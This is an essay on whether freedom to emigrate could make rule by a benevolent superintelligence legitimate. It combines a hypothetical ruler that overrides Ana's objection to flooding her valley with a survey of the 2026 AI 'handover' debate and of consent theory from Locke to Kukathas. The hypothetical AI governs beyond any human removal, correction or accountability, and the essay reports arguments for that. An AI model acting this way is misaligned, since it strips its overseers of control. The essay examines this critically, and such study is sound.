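# Would freedom to leave make rule by a benevolent superintelligence legitimate?

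## The question: a kind ruler, no accountability and an open door

Rule by a benevolent superintelligence means government by an artificial intelligence that is far more capable than any human and aims at people's good, but that people can neither remove nor overrule. No such government exists, but people have lived under human rulers who meant well and answered to nobody. An old defence of those rulers is that their subjects were free to leave. Someone could similarly argue that if an AI governs kindly and lets anyone leave, those who stay have no grounds to dispute its authority.

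Suppose an AI has governed a region of two million people for twenty years. The hospitals are good, the courts are quick, and no critic has ever gone to prison. Residents cannot vote the AI out, and no court or parliament can reverse its decisions. Anyone who dislikes this may leave, and the AI provides a free car ride to the border on request. One resident, Ana, grows apples in a valley that the AI has decided to flood for a reservoir. When she objects, the AI hears her out, gives her good reasons, pays her a fair price and goes ahead. If she cannot accept the decision, she can leave.

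Does the AI have the right to flood her valley?

### Ruling well and having the right to rule

The reservoir may be an excellent idea, but that doesn't settle whether the AI's rule is legitimate. How well the AI rules bears on whether its rule is justified. A government is justified when there is good reason to have it, usually because people live better under it than they would under any available alternative. On the facts given, Ana's ruler easily meets that standard.

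Legitimacy is a ruler's right to rule, which is different from ruling well or being popular. A legitimate ruler may make and enforce rules, and the people under it have a duty to obey, or at least not to obstruct. A surgeon has no right to operate on a patient who has clearly refused, even if the operation cures her. Most of the argument about benevolent rule is about whether the same is true of governing.

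Not every philosopher thinks it does. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that, roughly, someone has authority over you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following their directives than by trusting your own judgement. A superintelligence might meet that test in nearly every part of life. But Raz also allowed that on some matters, deciding for yourself is more important than deciding correctly, and how many matters fall into that group will be important to anyone in Ana's position.

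Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that their ruler has the right to rule. Sociologists since Max Weber have mostly used "legitimacy" in this sense, and a survey can measure it. But people can be wrong about whether a ruler has that right, so a high approval rating in Ana's region would not answer her question. The rating would also be weaker evidence than the same rating for a human government, because a ruler far better at argument than anyone it governs might be able to produce the belief at will.

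### Accountability, voice and exit

A ruler is accountable when someone else can demand an explanation from it, judge it and impose a consequence, such as reversing the decision or removing the ruler. Ana's ruler was courteous enough to give her an explanation, but it was unaccountable because nobody could act on what it told her.

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) gave the standard names to the two ways people can respond when an organisation disappoints them. Exit is leaving, as when a customer changes brands, a member resigns or a citizen emigrates. Voice is trying to change a ruler's conduct from within, by complaint, protest or vote. Ana has some voice, since she can complain and the AI listens, but she has no vote and can influence the AI only by persuading it. On paper, she has a full right of exit, which is a recognised freedom to leave a ruler's authority.

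In Hirschman's account, exit helps the person who leaves and also puts pressure on the organisation to improve. When a firm loses customers it loses revenue, which pushes its managers to find out what went wrong. This works only if the organisation depends on its members, as a king depended on his peasants for harvests and soldiers. An AI that runs its own power stations and factories could lose half its population and be no poorer. Ana could then get out of the region, but her exit would put no pressure on its ruler. Hirschman also saw that where leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality, and who would have complained most effectively, may be the first to go.

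### What "free to leave" can mean

The car at Ana's door makes her free to leave in one sense. The phrase "free to leave" has at least five senses, and a ruler can do well on one while failing another.

- May people leave? The law can permit it while the guards at the border prevent it. A right of exit also needs a guarantor, meaning whoever enforces it against those who would block it. In Ana's region the only candidate is the ruler she would be leaving, so her right lasts exactly as long as the AI's good will.
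- What does leaving cost? The exit cost is everything a person loses by going, including property, family, work, safety and standing. The free ride covers the smallest item on Ana's bill. She would be giving up her neighbours, her trade in local apples, and a reputation that means nothing two hundred miles away.
- Is there anywhere to go? The outside option is the life a person would have after leaving. One government's promise to let people out does not oblige another to let them in. If the same AI also governs the land across the border, the car takes Ana nowhere.
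- Do people know what is there? Ana can weigh the outside option only if she has a true picture of it. If her news and her letters all pass through the AI, she depends on her ruler for a description of its competitors.
- Can they take others with them? Ana has a nine-year-old son, a mother in a care home and a husband who likes the AI well enough. A child cannot decide to emigrate. And a congregation or a dialect survives departure only if many people go together.

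If a country's border is unguarded but its neighbours admit nobody, its people are allowed to leave but have nowhere to go. A ruler's defenders tend to emphasize that people may leave, while its critics tend to emphasize how hard it is to do so.

### The handover dispute of 2026

Ana's region is invented, but in the autumn of 2026 people began to argue publicly about whether to build something like her ruler. The argument was about handover, which means deliberately giving aligned AI systems lasting control of society. Aligned systems reliably pursue the aims people intend for them.

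The essayist Scott Alexander framed the question in October in a post called *Against Against Handover*. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, an issue of his technology newsletter, Alexander separated two ideas that critics tend to treat as one. Successionism holds that AI should succeed humans as rulers of the Earth, even at the expense of human interests, and almost everyone who works on AI safety opposes it. Handoverism puts human interests first and holds that aligned AIs in control may serve them best. Alexander finds handoverism plausible. He sketches five versions and seems to favour the most sweeping, in which people ask a godlike AI to arrange the world as it sees fit.

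The scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she wrote *Handing over humanity* (2026), which quotes a man who builds AI at one of the big laboratories and expects a benevolent AI to rule everyone for good. He told her he did not prefer that outcome but thought it "still much better than what I actually fear most", which was that everybody might die. It is hard to establish how many people agree with him. By Parekh's account, she estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the laboratories holds some version of the view, with a higher share among people in core roles inside them. The estimate is informal, and it covers both people who would welcome such a ruler and people who are merely resigned to one. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) repeats the figure as the share of the community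 that supports handover, which is a stronger claim.

People who accept a ruler because they see no alternative have hardly granted it a right to rule. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, calls the expectation of AI control a "silent consensus", and he told a Harvard audience in October: "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable." According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball despises the idea and argues that its adherents have overestimated how fast AI displaces people. He conceded that he could be wrong, and that if autonomous AI companies begin to beat human competitors, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window". He later published an adapted version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), on OpenAI's website, with a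 note that the views were his own. If he has described the mood correctly, much of the apparent support for handing control to AI is a prediction that it will happen.

The quarrel reached the general press on 25 November, when the news site Axios published *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026). Citing unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, Mills reported that a consensus had developed among some employees of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The reasoning she described starts from self-driving cars: once statistics show that they drive more safely than people, people should drive much less. Likewise, the argument goes, once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational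 and perhaps unethical.

Even if every step of that argument is right, it shows only that the AI's rule is justified, not that it is legitimate. The argument concludes that the AI would decide better, but the AI also decided well about Ana's reservoir, and that left open whether it had the right to decide.

Mills also drew on past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which support less than the headlines suggest. Amodei did say in February, of decisions on which people's lives and safety depend, that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) quotes, without context, his prediction that AI systems will be "ordering humans or other AI systems around". The fuller quotation in Mills's article describes a research group in which the AI acts as the professor and people do the work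 of graduate students. Amodei also expects "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", including some in which humans would decide worse, which is close to the exception that Raz allowed. He came nearer to discussing government in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. There he suggested one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans", though he noted that human values could supply the standard.

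Amodei responded the day the report appeared. He called the suggestion that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI "absurd", and wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify sacrificing "legitimacy or self-determination". According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he compared the matter to the long argument over autocracy, saying that a central authority's speed is no reason to give up self-determination. He complained that Axios had blurred the difference between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task from beginning to end. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reported that he opposes handing governance to AI but has a more mixed view of handing it tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Axios stood by its original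 story.

His distinction is sound for cars, but it gets harder to apply as the tasks grow. An AI that allocates a region's water and sets its hospital budgets is in effect governing, whether or not anyone voted to put it in office.

Readers of Amodei's record disagree about his denial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found it consistent with Amodei's other public statements and thought the Axios framing uncharitable. Williams does not believe the denial, citing Amodei's own writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

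Amodei's rivals had taken much the same public position. Alexandr Wang, who heads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that a cure for cancer in exchange for "all agency and control and voice in the future" was "a terrible sales pitch". OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman signed with co-founder Greg Brockman on 30 November, goes further and gives human control as a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Amodei retorted that some chief executives repeat such slogans "without actually doing anything different in their products".

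The writer Garrison Lovely thinks all of them skipped a step. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) writes of the attempt to build machines that replace human labour, "No one voted for this, nor would they if given the chance." He argues that a legitimate democratic process would begin by asking whether to build them. He objects that when Anthropic and a nonprofit gathered about 1,000 Americans to help revise the written principles that guide Claude, the company alone decided what to do with the answers. Like Ana, the participants had a voice but no way to hold the decision-maker accountable. Teslo raises a similar worry about the finished regime: "It is difficult to see what democracy would mean in such a world." She adds that it is not clear where most of humanity would get to consent to it.

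Mowshowitz also dislikes handover, but he thinks its critics have nothing better to offer. The alternatives he has seen either involve something worse or would quickly fail, and the only less doomed plan he knows that avoids handover is not to build superintelligent AI. He considers a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak for people to stay in control by using AI to monitor AI. The proposal requires a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one. If Mowshowitz is right and superintelligence arrives anyway, the practical question becomes what terms people could get from such a ruler, rather than whether to have one, and a right to leave is an obvious term to ask for.

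In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) declares, "I do not consent." He would object even if the AI turned out well. He holds that perfect alignment is impossible because every person, group and artificial mind is a coalition of wills competing for control, with no single will for a ruler to serve. No settlement lets all of those wills win, so "a permanent peace means permanent losers", and he thinks the losers are right to reject their disempowerment. He hopes that if enough people write down what they want, a machine that receives control of the human story might remember their words and hand control back.

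Suppose the AI does not hand power back. It rules as kindly as promised and offers Zhou a car to the border. If he stays, has he withdrawn his refusal?

Consent theorists hold that a ruler has the right to rule only those who have agreed to it. Some of them count staying, where a person could have left, as tacit consent, meaning agreement inferred from conduct rather than words. On their theory, the ruler's legitimacy depends almost entirely on how free people were to leave, and Zhou's written "no" has to be weighed against his decision to stay. Republicans, in the philosophical sense, object instead to domination, which Philip Pettit and others understand as being subject to another's uncontrolled power to interfere, whether or not that power is ever used. They understand freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody holds such power over you. On this view, the wrong in Ana's valley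 is that the AI could have flooded it for a bad reason as easily as for a good one and nobody could have stopped it. A republican will want to know whether the car at the door changes that.

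## The argument from consent: does staying count as agreeing?

A ruler that wanted Zhou's obedience could answer his written refusal with an argument that is about 2,400 years old:

1. Anyone who consents to a ruler's authority has a duty to obey that ruler.
2. Anyone who is free to leave and stays consents.
3. This ruler leaves everyone free to go.

If all three premises are true, everyone who stays has a duty to obey, and the ruler governs them by right.

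Premise 1 gives the argument most of its appeal. Consent turns an intruder into a guest, and if it can also make a ruler legitimate, the AI does not have to justify its rule by the quality of its hospitals. *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (Simmons 1979) explains that, for consent theorists, even someone born into a perfect state "remains free" to decline membership, because nobody may decide for another person what is in that person's interest. On this view, a useful reservoir is not enough to make Ana's ruler legitimate, so the ruler needs premise 2.

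### Socrates in prison and Locke on the highway

In 399 BC an Athenian jury sentenced Socrates to death, and his friend Crito offered to help him escape from prison. In *The Speech of the Laws*, a passage from Plato's dialogue *Crito*, Socrates imagines the laws of Athens objecting. They argue that any Athenian who has come of age and seen how the city works may leave with his goods, and that whoever stays "has entered into an implied contract" to do as they command. They add that Socrates showed he was satisfied with the city, since he left only for military service and one trip to the Isthmus, had his children there, and did not propose banishment as his penalty at his trial, though he could have.

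An Athenian citizen like Socrates had to obey the laws or persuade the city that they were wrong, and he could make his case in an assembly where he had a vote. Ana can argue with the AI, but she has no vote, and the AI decides whether she has won. The speech also doesn't rest on agreement alone. *Political Obligation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, identifies at least four kinds of argument in it, including one that Socrates owes the laws obedience for his birth, upbringing and education. If he does, he would owe it even if he had not been free to leave.

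In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke argues that people are naturally free and that only their own consent can subject them to a government. Hardly anyone had expressly consented, so Locke looked for consent in what people do. In section 119 he writes that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory gives tacit consent to its laws. Owning land is enough, and so is lodging for a week or travelling on the highway.

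This consent gives a ruler only limited authority. In section 121, the duty to obey begins and ends with the enjoyment, so a landowner who gives up his land may join another commonwealth or help to found one wherever there is unclaimed land. In section 122, Locke compares people who live quietly under a government to a guest in someone else's house, who has to follow the house rules during his visit but does not join the family. Only an express promise makes someone a member, and a member can never leave unless the government collapses or expels him. The right to leave therefore belongs to people who have made no such promise. On Locke's terms, Ana's ruler could claim at most her obedience while she stays.

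Simmons points out that Locke's test is also far too easy to pass, because it implies that everyone living under even the worst tyranny has consented to it. The classic consent theorists thought a government was legitimate only if every one of its subjects had consented, and they counted residence as consent because every subject could be said to reside there.

### Hume's peasant

David Hume thought that consent was the best foundation for government, but that almost no government had ever rested on it. In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), he argued that a person can consent tacitly only if he thinks the matter depends on his choice. People born under an established government think they owe it allegiance by birth, so their staying does not count as consent.

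He then asked what leaving would involve for someone with no money:

- A poor peasant or artisan speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages. Hume doubted that anyone could seriously call him free to leave his country.
- A man wakes on a ship after others have carried him aboard asleep. If he stays on board only because he would drown in the ocean, he has not agreed to obey the captain.

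The free car to the border answers part of Hume's objection, since Ana can leave without risking her life and will have the price of her orchard in the bank. But it doesn't address his point that staying counts as consent only if people believe they have a choice. A resident who grew up thinking of the AI's rule as a fact of life, like the climate, has not agreed to it by staying.

Hume found one good case of tacit consent, that of a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws. But he added that rulers expect less allegiance from such settlers than from the native-born. If allegiance came from consent, they should expect more.

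### When silence means yes

Simmons accepts that people often consent by keeping quiet. A chairman tells his board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, and everybody now has a duty to turn up on Tuesday. If the chairman had asked objectors to signal by "lopping off" an arm at the elbow, their silence would have meant nothing. From cases like this Simmons draws five conditions:

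- The person knows that the situation calls for consent.
- There is a reasonable period for objecting, and the person knows how to object.
- It is clear when that period ends.
- Objecting is reasonable and reasonably easy to do.
- Objecting does not have extremely harmful consequences for the person who objects.

Ordinary governments fail at the start of this list because they never ask anyone to choose. An AI could write to each resident at eighteen, explain that staying beyond the nineteenth birthday will count as acceptance, and offer to pay for the move. Simmons considers a scheme of this kind, including help with emigration for the poor, and doubts that it would work. The things people value most are often their home, family and friends, which they can't take with them. He thinks emigration may well be a disaster for most people, "if only a small one", and in that case staying cannot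 serve as a sign of consent, however the choice is presented.

He also separates consent, which is something a person does at a particular time, from approval, which is an attitude. Only consent can create a duty. Ana's husband approves of the AI, but that gives it no authority over him, just as being fond of a neighbour wouldn't give the neighbour authority over him.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls similarly argued that a right to emigrate does not make people's acceptance of the state's authority free, because their society's language, culture and attachments start to shape them so early and usually hold them so strongly. By contrast, he thought people freely accept a church's authority where the law protects liberty of conscience. The state is unusual among the things people can leave, since someone who leaves a church keeps the same house, job and native language.

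### Defending residence

The philosopher Harry Beran thought this standard was too strict, since people often make binding promises in desperate situations. Klosko (1991) restates two of Beran's examples in *Reformist Consent and Political Obligation*. A patient will die without treatment, and the hospital admits only people who promise to follow its rules. An innocent woman will go to prison for murder unless she hires an expensive lawyer. Both would rather not promise anything, but the patient still has to follow the rules and the woman still has to pay the lawyer. In Beran's view, a hard choice between accepting a government and emigrating can bind people in the same way.

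Klosko agrees that the patient and the client are bound by their promises. He argues that they are bound because the hospital did not cause the illness and the lawyer did not bring the charge. If an agent of the hospital had infected the patient with a virus that only this hospital could cure, and the patient had promised half his income for life in return for the cure, nobody would hold him to it. A state that tells people to consent or leave is like the hospital that infected its patient, because it has created the predicament in order to get the promise.

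Stephen Puryear's *Consent by Residence* (2019) makes the fullest recent case for the other side. It argues that staying can count as consent if people want to stay, even if they could not leave. Puryear borrows Locke's example of a man who wakes in a locked room with a friend he has been longing to see. The man cannot leave, but he stays voluntarily because he is delighted to be there. Puryear guesses that fewer than ten per cent of people in the United States stay only because they have no way out, and he grants that those people have not consented by staying.

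If contentment is enough for consent in the locked room, a kind AI could claim the consent of most of its people, since they would probably want to stay. But their freedom to leave would then be irrelevant, because a ruler could close the border, keep everyone happy and claim their consent just the same. Puryear also says that he is describing people's willingness to live in a place, and doesn't claim that they accept its government. Ana, for example, objects to the flood because she is very willing to live in her valley.

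Puryear must also show that people ought to know what staying means. He reasons that educated adults understand that they submit to another country's authority when they travel there, and need take only a small step to see that they consent to their own country's authority by remaining. That step is larger than he allows. A tourist knows that the local police will arrest her if she steals, and she can know the same about the police at home without thinking she ever agreed to their authority.

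Beran would let groups secede as well as let individuals emigrate. Webb (2006) explains in *Is There a Liberal Right to Secede from a Liberal State?* that, on this view, only a person's own consent can make them a member of any association, including a state, so a majority in part of a territory may secede and take that part with them. Beran also proposed setting aside a "dissenters' territory" for individuals who reject the state's authority but live among people who accept it.

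An AI that allowed secession would offer much more than a car, because Ana's valley could vote to leave and keep its orchards. Few existing states allow this. Sam (2021), in *The Right of Exit*, observes that under international law a group of dissidents may leave a country freely but needs the country's permission to keep any of the land. Secession also wouldn't make everyone's membership voluntary, because people in the valley like Ana's husband would live under a government they had voted against. Lister argues that some leading theories of self-determination would make transfers of population almost inevitable in practice. A family that has to move because its neighbours seceded has not gained much freedom. Giving dissenters a separate territory would spare their neighbours this, but the dissenters would have to move instead.

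### A right to leave and no right to arrive

Article 13(2) of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own, and to return to their own, but no right to enter another country. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main binding treaty on the subject, has the same gap.

People fleeing persecution have some legal protection against being sent back, but Ana could not use it because nobody is persecuting her. Residents of a kind autocracy may therefore find it harder to get into another country than victims of a cruel autocracy do.

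Locke could partly avoid this problem because he assumed that there was unclaimed land for the discontented to settle. Today states claim almost all the habitable land on Earth. If no country will admit Ana, premise 3 is false, even if the AI is willing to let her leave. It is also false if the same AI governs every country that would admit her.

Philosophers disagree about whether it is unjust for people to have a right to leave their state but no right to enter another. Christopher Heath Wellman defends this arrangement on the basis of freedom of association, which he thinks lets citizens leave a state and lets states turn newcomers away. Sharp (2023), in *The Right to Emigrate*, thinks a right to leave brings with it some right to enter.

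Sharp's survey also undermines the argument from consent by examining why people should have a right to leave. He finds good reasons in the protection of basic rights, personal freedom and social equality. Anna Stilz, whose work he discusses, appeals to people's interest in developing what Rawls called the moral powers, which are a sense of justice and the ability to form and revise a view of the good life. These reasons concern what leaving does for people who may want to go, and none of them requires that those who stay have agreed to anything. A ruler can therefore owe its people the freedom to leave, and provide it, without gaining any authority over those who stay.

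### Putting the premises to Ana's ruler

**Who set the terms?** Puryear describes a host who announces that anyone still at his party after ten o'clock agrees to pay towards the cleaning. The guests who stay owe him money, but only because it is his house. If a guest had made the same announcement, the others could have stayed without owing anything. Similarly, the AI can make staying count as consent only if it already has the right to decide who may live in the region and on what conditions. Premise 2 fails here because it assumes a right very close to the one the argument is meant to establish.

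**Could people refuse at the start?** Suppose two million people already lived in the region when the AI took over. They then had to accept its rule or leave, though they had previously been able to live there without accepting it. By Klosko's test, staying does not bind them because the AI created this choice, so premise 2 fails again. Klosko suggests that a state could instead let people who refuse remain and withhold its benefits from them. But its main benefits, such as defence, are hard to withhold from one household in a street.

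A referendum would show that the people who voted yes had consented. Locke thought a majority vote also counted as the consent of the rest, because people who join a political community agree to accept the majority's decisions. But a referendum could not show that people born later had consented.

The start also matters because people could have answered from outside the AI's power only before the handover. Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, a paper on how AI systems should handle consent, lists the conditions that make consent valid, including that the person giving it is not subjugated by the party receiving it. After twenty years of rule, every resident the AI might ask is already in its power.

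Someone who settles in the region as an adult, after comparing the AI's laws with those of other countries, is like the foreigner in Hume's example. Premise 2 is true of her if it is true of anyone, so whether she has a duty to obey depends on premise 1. Locke denied that anyone could consent to "the absolute, arbitrary power of another", and a ruler that nobody can overrule seems to hold that kind of power even if it uses it gently. Simmons disagrees with Locke. He thinks a person can bind herself to an autocratic government by deliberate consent, much as a promise to a villain can be a real promise, although other duties may outweigh the duty this creates.

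If Simmons is right, the AI may have a right to rule the nurse but not Ana, who lives next door. That result is awkward because both women live below the same planned dam. Simmons notes that the classic theorists could have accepted legitimacy over only some citizens, but that as far as he knows none did.

Ana's nine-year-old son cannot consent and cannot leave by himself, so premises 2 and 3 are both false of him. Locke held that a child is born a subject of no government and that a father cannot bind his son to one. The boy can choose when he grows up, but he can keep the family's land only if he accepts the government that comes with it.

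By then the AI will have run his school for thirteen years. Puryear makes an exception for people whose desire to stay comes from manipulation that bypasses their reason, and he thinks ordinary patriotic teaching in liberal democracies falls well short of that. A superintelligent teacher might not manipulate him in this way either. But neither the boy nor his mother could reliably tell, and premise 2 requires that he made up his own mind.

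It is hard to attribute tacit consent to someone who refuses openly, as Zhou has. On Simmons's account, tacit consent is a meaningful silence, and Zhou has not been silent. *Locke, Simmons, and Consent* (Davis 2017) treats tacit consent as a reasonable presumption that evidence can rebut, and a published refusal is about as strong as such evidence gets. *Tacit Consent and Political Legitimacy* (Cíbik 2022) defines tacit consent as the absence of active dissent rather than by residence, which also excludes Zhou.

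Only Puryear's theory gives the AI's claim much support, because he holds that people can consent by what they knowingly do, even if they mean the opposite. A diner who says he won't pay and then orders the fish still owes for it, but the restaurant owned the fish and so was entitled to charge for it. Zhou owes obedience on the same basis only if the AI was entitled to make obedience a condition of his living at home, so here, too, premise 2 depends on authority that the AI has not yet shown it has.

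### What cheaper departure would change

A superintelligence could do far more for people who want to leave than any government has done. It could pay for language lessons and a new orchard, help a whole congregation move together, negotiate places in other countries, or build a town on land it promises never to govern. Hume's peasant would have his passage paid and a job waiting for him. For an unmarried engineer of twenty-five with friends abroad and skills she could use anywhere, leaving would be so easy that staying might begin to count as evidence of what she has accepted.

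These measures could make premise 3 true, and they remove much of Simmons's worry about harm. They would do less for Ana, who has a mother in a care home and a husband who wants to stay. Sharp notes that emigration involves losses no state can make up for, and that people also have a moral right to remain where they are. Making it easier to leave also doesn't change the terms of staying. Nor does it give the superintelligence the right to set them, just as a stranger who moves into your house doesn't come to own it by offering to pay for your removal van.

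The objection would be much weaker in a place where nobody lived before the AI arrived, and where every adult came by choice after reading the rules. Robert Nozick, Michael Otsuka and Chandran Kukathas have each described societies based on people's freedom to join and leave.

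## Societies built on free entry and departure

Ana was born where she lives, and her only alternative is a life among strangers. Suppose instead that the world held thousands of small communities, each with its own rules, and that anyone could move easily between them. Some would be democracies, some would be monasteries, and an AI would run one or two. On the strongest liberal view of exit, the members' freedom to go elsewhere is enough to make each community's rule over them legitimate, even without elections or a bill of rights.

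Nozick, Kukathas and Otsuka each defend a version of this view, but they disagree about when people count as free to leave. Kukathas requires only that nobody stop them, while Otsuka requires that they have a good education, full compensation and an uninhabited island to move to.

### Nozick's possible worlds

Robert Nozick opens part III of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with a thought experiment in which you can imagine any world you like and then live in it. Every rational inhabitant has the same power, so the people you imagine can leave for worlds they imagine, and the inhabitants of those worlds can leave in turn. Nozick calls a world an "association" if everyone may leave it and an "east-berlin" if some people may not. An association is stable if none of its members can think of another lasting association they would rather join, so they all choose to stay.

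An association ruled by a tyrant cannot be stable. Suppose ten people grow 100 baskets of apples a year. One of them, who grows only five, makes himself king and keeps 40. The other nine are left with 60 baskets but could have 95 without him, so they imagine the same orchard without the king and go there. In general, an association is stable only if no smaller group of its members would all be better off on their own. Economists use a closely related idea, the core of a game, which is the set of divisions of goods in which no group could make all its members better off by withdrawing with what it has.

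Free departure also affects what each person receives. An association will admit a newcomer only if

value to the members of having her ≥ value to the members of what they give her.

If one association offers a person much less than she is worth to it, another can outbid it. Offers therefore rise until she gets her marginal contribution, which is the difference her presence makes to the others. Nozick presented this as an intuitive argument rather than a proof, and admitted he had not shown that stable associations exist. For example, if a community's total wealth grew with the square of its membership, people would keep leaving every community for a larger one.

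The bidding helps only people who have something to offer. A superintelligence that does not need its people would have no reason to bid for Ana, so what she received would depend on its generosity.

In Nozick's model, someone could imagine a world of people who want above all to be his slaves, and they would never leave. Nozick ruled this out by forbidding the imaginer to describe people in any way that he knows will cause them to prefer his world to all others. This rule would hardly restrict human founders, who know little about how to produce a particular desire in someone. A superintelligence that runs the schools might know a great deal about it, so the rule could restrict it far more.

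### From imagined worlds to real communities

For the real world, Nozick proposes what he calls a framework, a wide range of communities that people may found, reshape, leave, and enter if the members admit them. He thinks people differ too much for one kind of society to suit them all, and asks the reader to picture Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and the baseball manager Casey Stengel living in the same utopia. He adds that even if one society were best for everyone, nobody could design it by reasoning alone, so people would have to try many communities and abandon the ones they found unsatisfactory.

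The communities themselves need not be free. They may restrict books, regulate sex or share all property, because "people may contract into various restrictions which the government may not legitimately impose". On this account a strict community gets its authority from the agreement its members made when they joined.

Nozick was less sure about a community that changes after people have joined. He thought "If you don't like it here, don't join" a better answer to a critic than "If you don't like it here, leave", since it is hard to leave once you have built a life somewhere. He remarked that friends of liberty never thought that "the existence of America made legitimate the practices of Czarist Russia". His remedy is a clause in the joining contract that entitles members to compensation if the community departs from an agreed structure, which they can spend on leaving. Ana's ruler did pay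 her for the orchard, but no contract obliged it to. She was born in the region, so she never had the chance to bargain for one before joining.

Nozick also lists ways in which real communities differ from the imagined worlds of his model. Finding out about other communities and moving to them costs money, and some communities may try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. *The framework for utopia*, by Bader, points out that someone in the model stays only if she can think of nothing better, whereas in real life she may stay because moving is too expensive, because someone is stopping her, or because she wrongly believes that the community she would prefer is about to collapse. Her staying is then no evidence that she thinks her community is the best.

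Even real contentment would not be enough to make the rule legitimate. Bader points out that the utopian argument depends only on whether people's present preferences match their community, not on how the match came about. A ruler could therefore achieve stability by brainwashing or killing the discontented. Nozick forbids both elsewhere in the book, but he does so by appealing to individual rights, which would protect people whether or not they could leave.

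### Kukathas's archipelago

In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), Chandran Kukathas compares a free society to a sea with many islands. Each island is a community with authority over its own members, and no island may interfere with another. *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (2003), a review in the magazine Policy, explains that this society is liberal because people can create islands and move between them, however illiberal life on each island may be. Most liberals would agree that a liberal society needs freedom of association and exit, but Kukathas is unusual in thinking that these freedoms are enough to make a society liberal.

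According to Fagan, in *Escaping the Cultural Context of Human Rights* (2006), most political theorists ask what a government should do, while Kukathas asks who should have authority. Kukathas thinks that people in a diverse society share too few values to agree on what a government should promote. Even personal autonomy isn't a shared value, because some communities don't value it. If the state makes those communities encourage their members to question their beliefs, it forces people to act against their consciences, which Kukathas considers a serious wrong. He therefore builds his theory on a single right, to associate with other people and to dissociate from them.

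One of Kukathas's examples is a Muslim fisherman in Kelantan, Malaysia, who knows little of the world beyond his district. He has his family, his friends, his skill and his faith, and Kukathas suggests he may have an interest in being left alone with his beliefs. Another example is Fatima, a wife and mother in a village, who has never wanted any other life and may not even know she could leave. Baccarini and Perhat (2021) examine her case at length in *Living According to Conscience*. Kukathas says she is free because nobody would stop her from leaving and she has not rejected the life she has. This is a weaker requirement than tacit consent, because Fatima has not agreed to anything and, in Kukathas's view, does not need to.

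Baccarini and Perhat quote his admission that communities in his archipelago could practise female genital mutilation and the physical oppression of women, and that many children would be "at the mercy of their groups". He accepts these consequences because he thinks it would be worse to let a state decide what is morally right for people who disagree about it.

### A costly choice or no choice

Susan Moller Okin argued in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that the freedom to leave a group is worth much less to women than to men. Patriarchal groups often give girls less schooling than boys, marry them young, and raise them to see themselves as obedient wives and mothers, so the members with most reason to leave are often the least able to. A girl who leaves school at twelve and has two children by nineteen may have a legal right to go, but by the time she is old enough to use it, she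 has no qualifications or money and cannot leave her children behind.

Okin also pointed out that many of these women don't want to leave. They love their religion or their people, and want fair treatment within the group. Their weak position outside the group makes fair treatment harder to get, because leaders can safely ignore complaints from women who have nowhere else to go.

Kukathas replies that a woman who rejects her group's rules keeps her liberty as long as she may leave. He grants that she may lose a great deal by leaving, but insists that "The magnitude of the cost does not affect the freedom" (quoted in *The Inviolable Conscience*, Mises Review, 2005). In his view, she is still free to decide whether to accept that loss. He compares her with an employee whose boss raises her wages to keep her. The raise makes resigning more costly, but nobody would say the boss has done anything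 wrong.

He is right about the wages. But a group can make leaving harder either by improving life inside or by worsening the life a person could have outside, and only the first is like a pay rise. Baccarini and Perhat imagine a woman called Meliha, who hates her life in a closed community. At first she stays because she has been misled into thinking there is nowhere else to go. If she learned the truth and left, she would probably die on the journey, and if she survived she could not support herself, because her community's practices have kept her from learning how to live anywhere else. Meliha's community is like Klosko's hospital, which infects a patient and then charges him for the cure. By this test, Ana's ruler does nothing wrong by running hospitals so good that people hate to leave them, but it would do wrong if its schools taught children only what was useful inside the region.

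A person can have nowhere else to go even though no single group has closed off every alternative. *Thinking About Groups* (2017), an essay on the blog Crooked Timber, describes an association that shuns a family and ostracises any white person who refuses to join in. Everybody is merely choosing whom to associate with, yet together they produce an "apartheid-like social order" that some people have no practical way to escape. In a milder case from Nozick, almost everyone wants to live in communist communities, so a dissenter might have "no alternative but to conform". Nozick denies that the others would be forcing him or violating his rights. Even if nobody has wronged the dissenter, it doesn't follow that the commune gains a right to rule him when he gives in.

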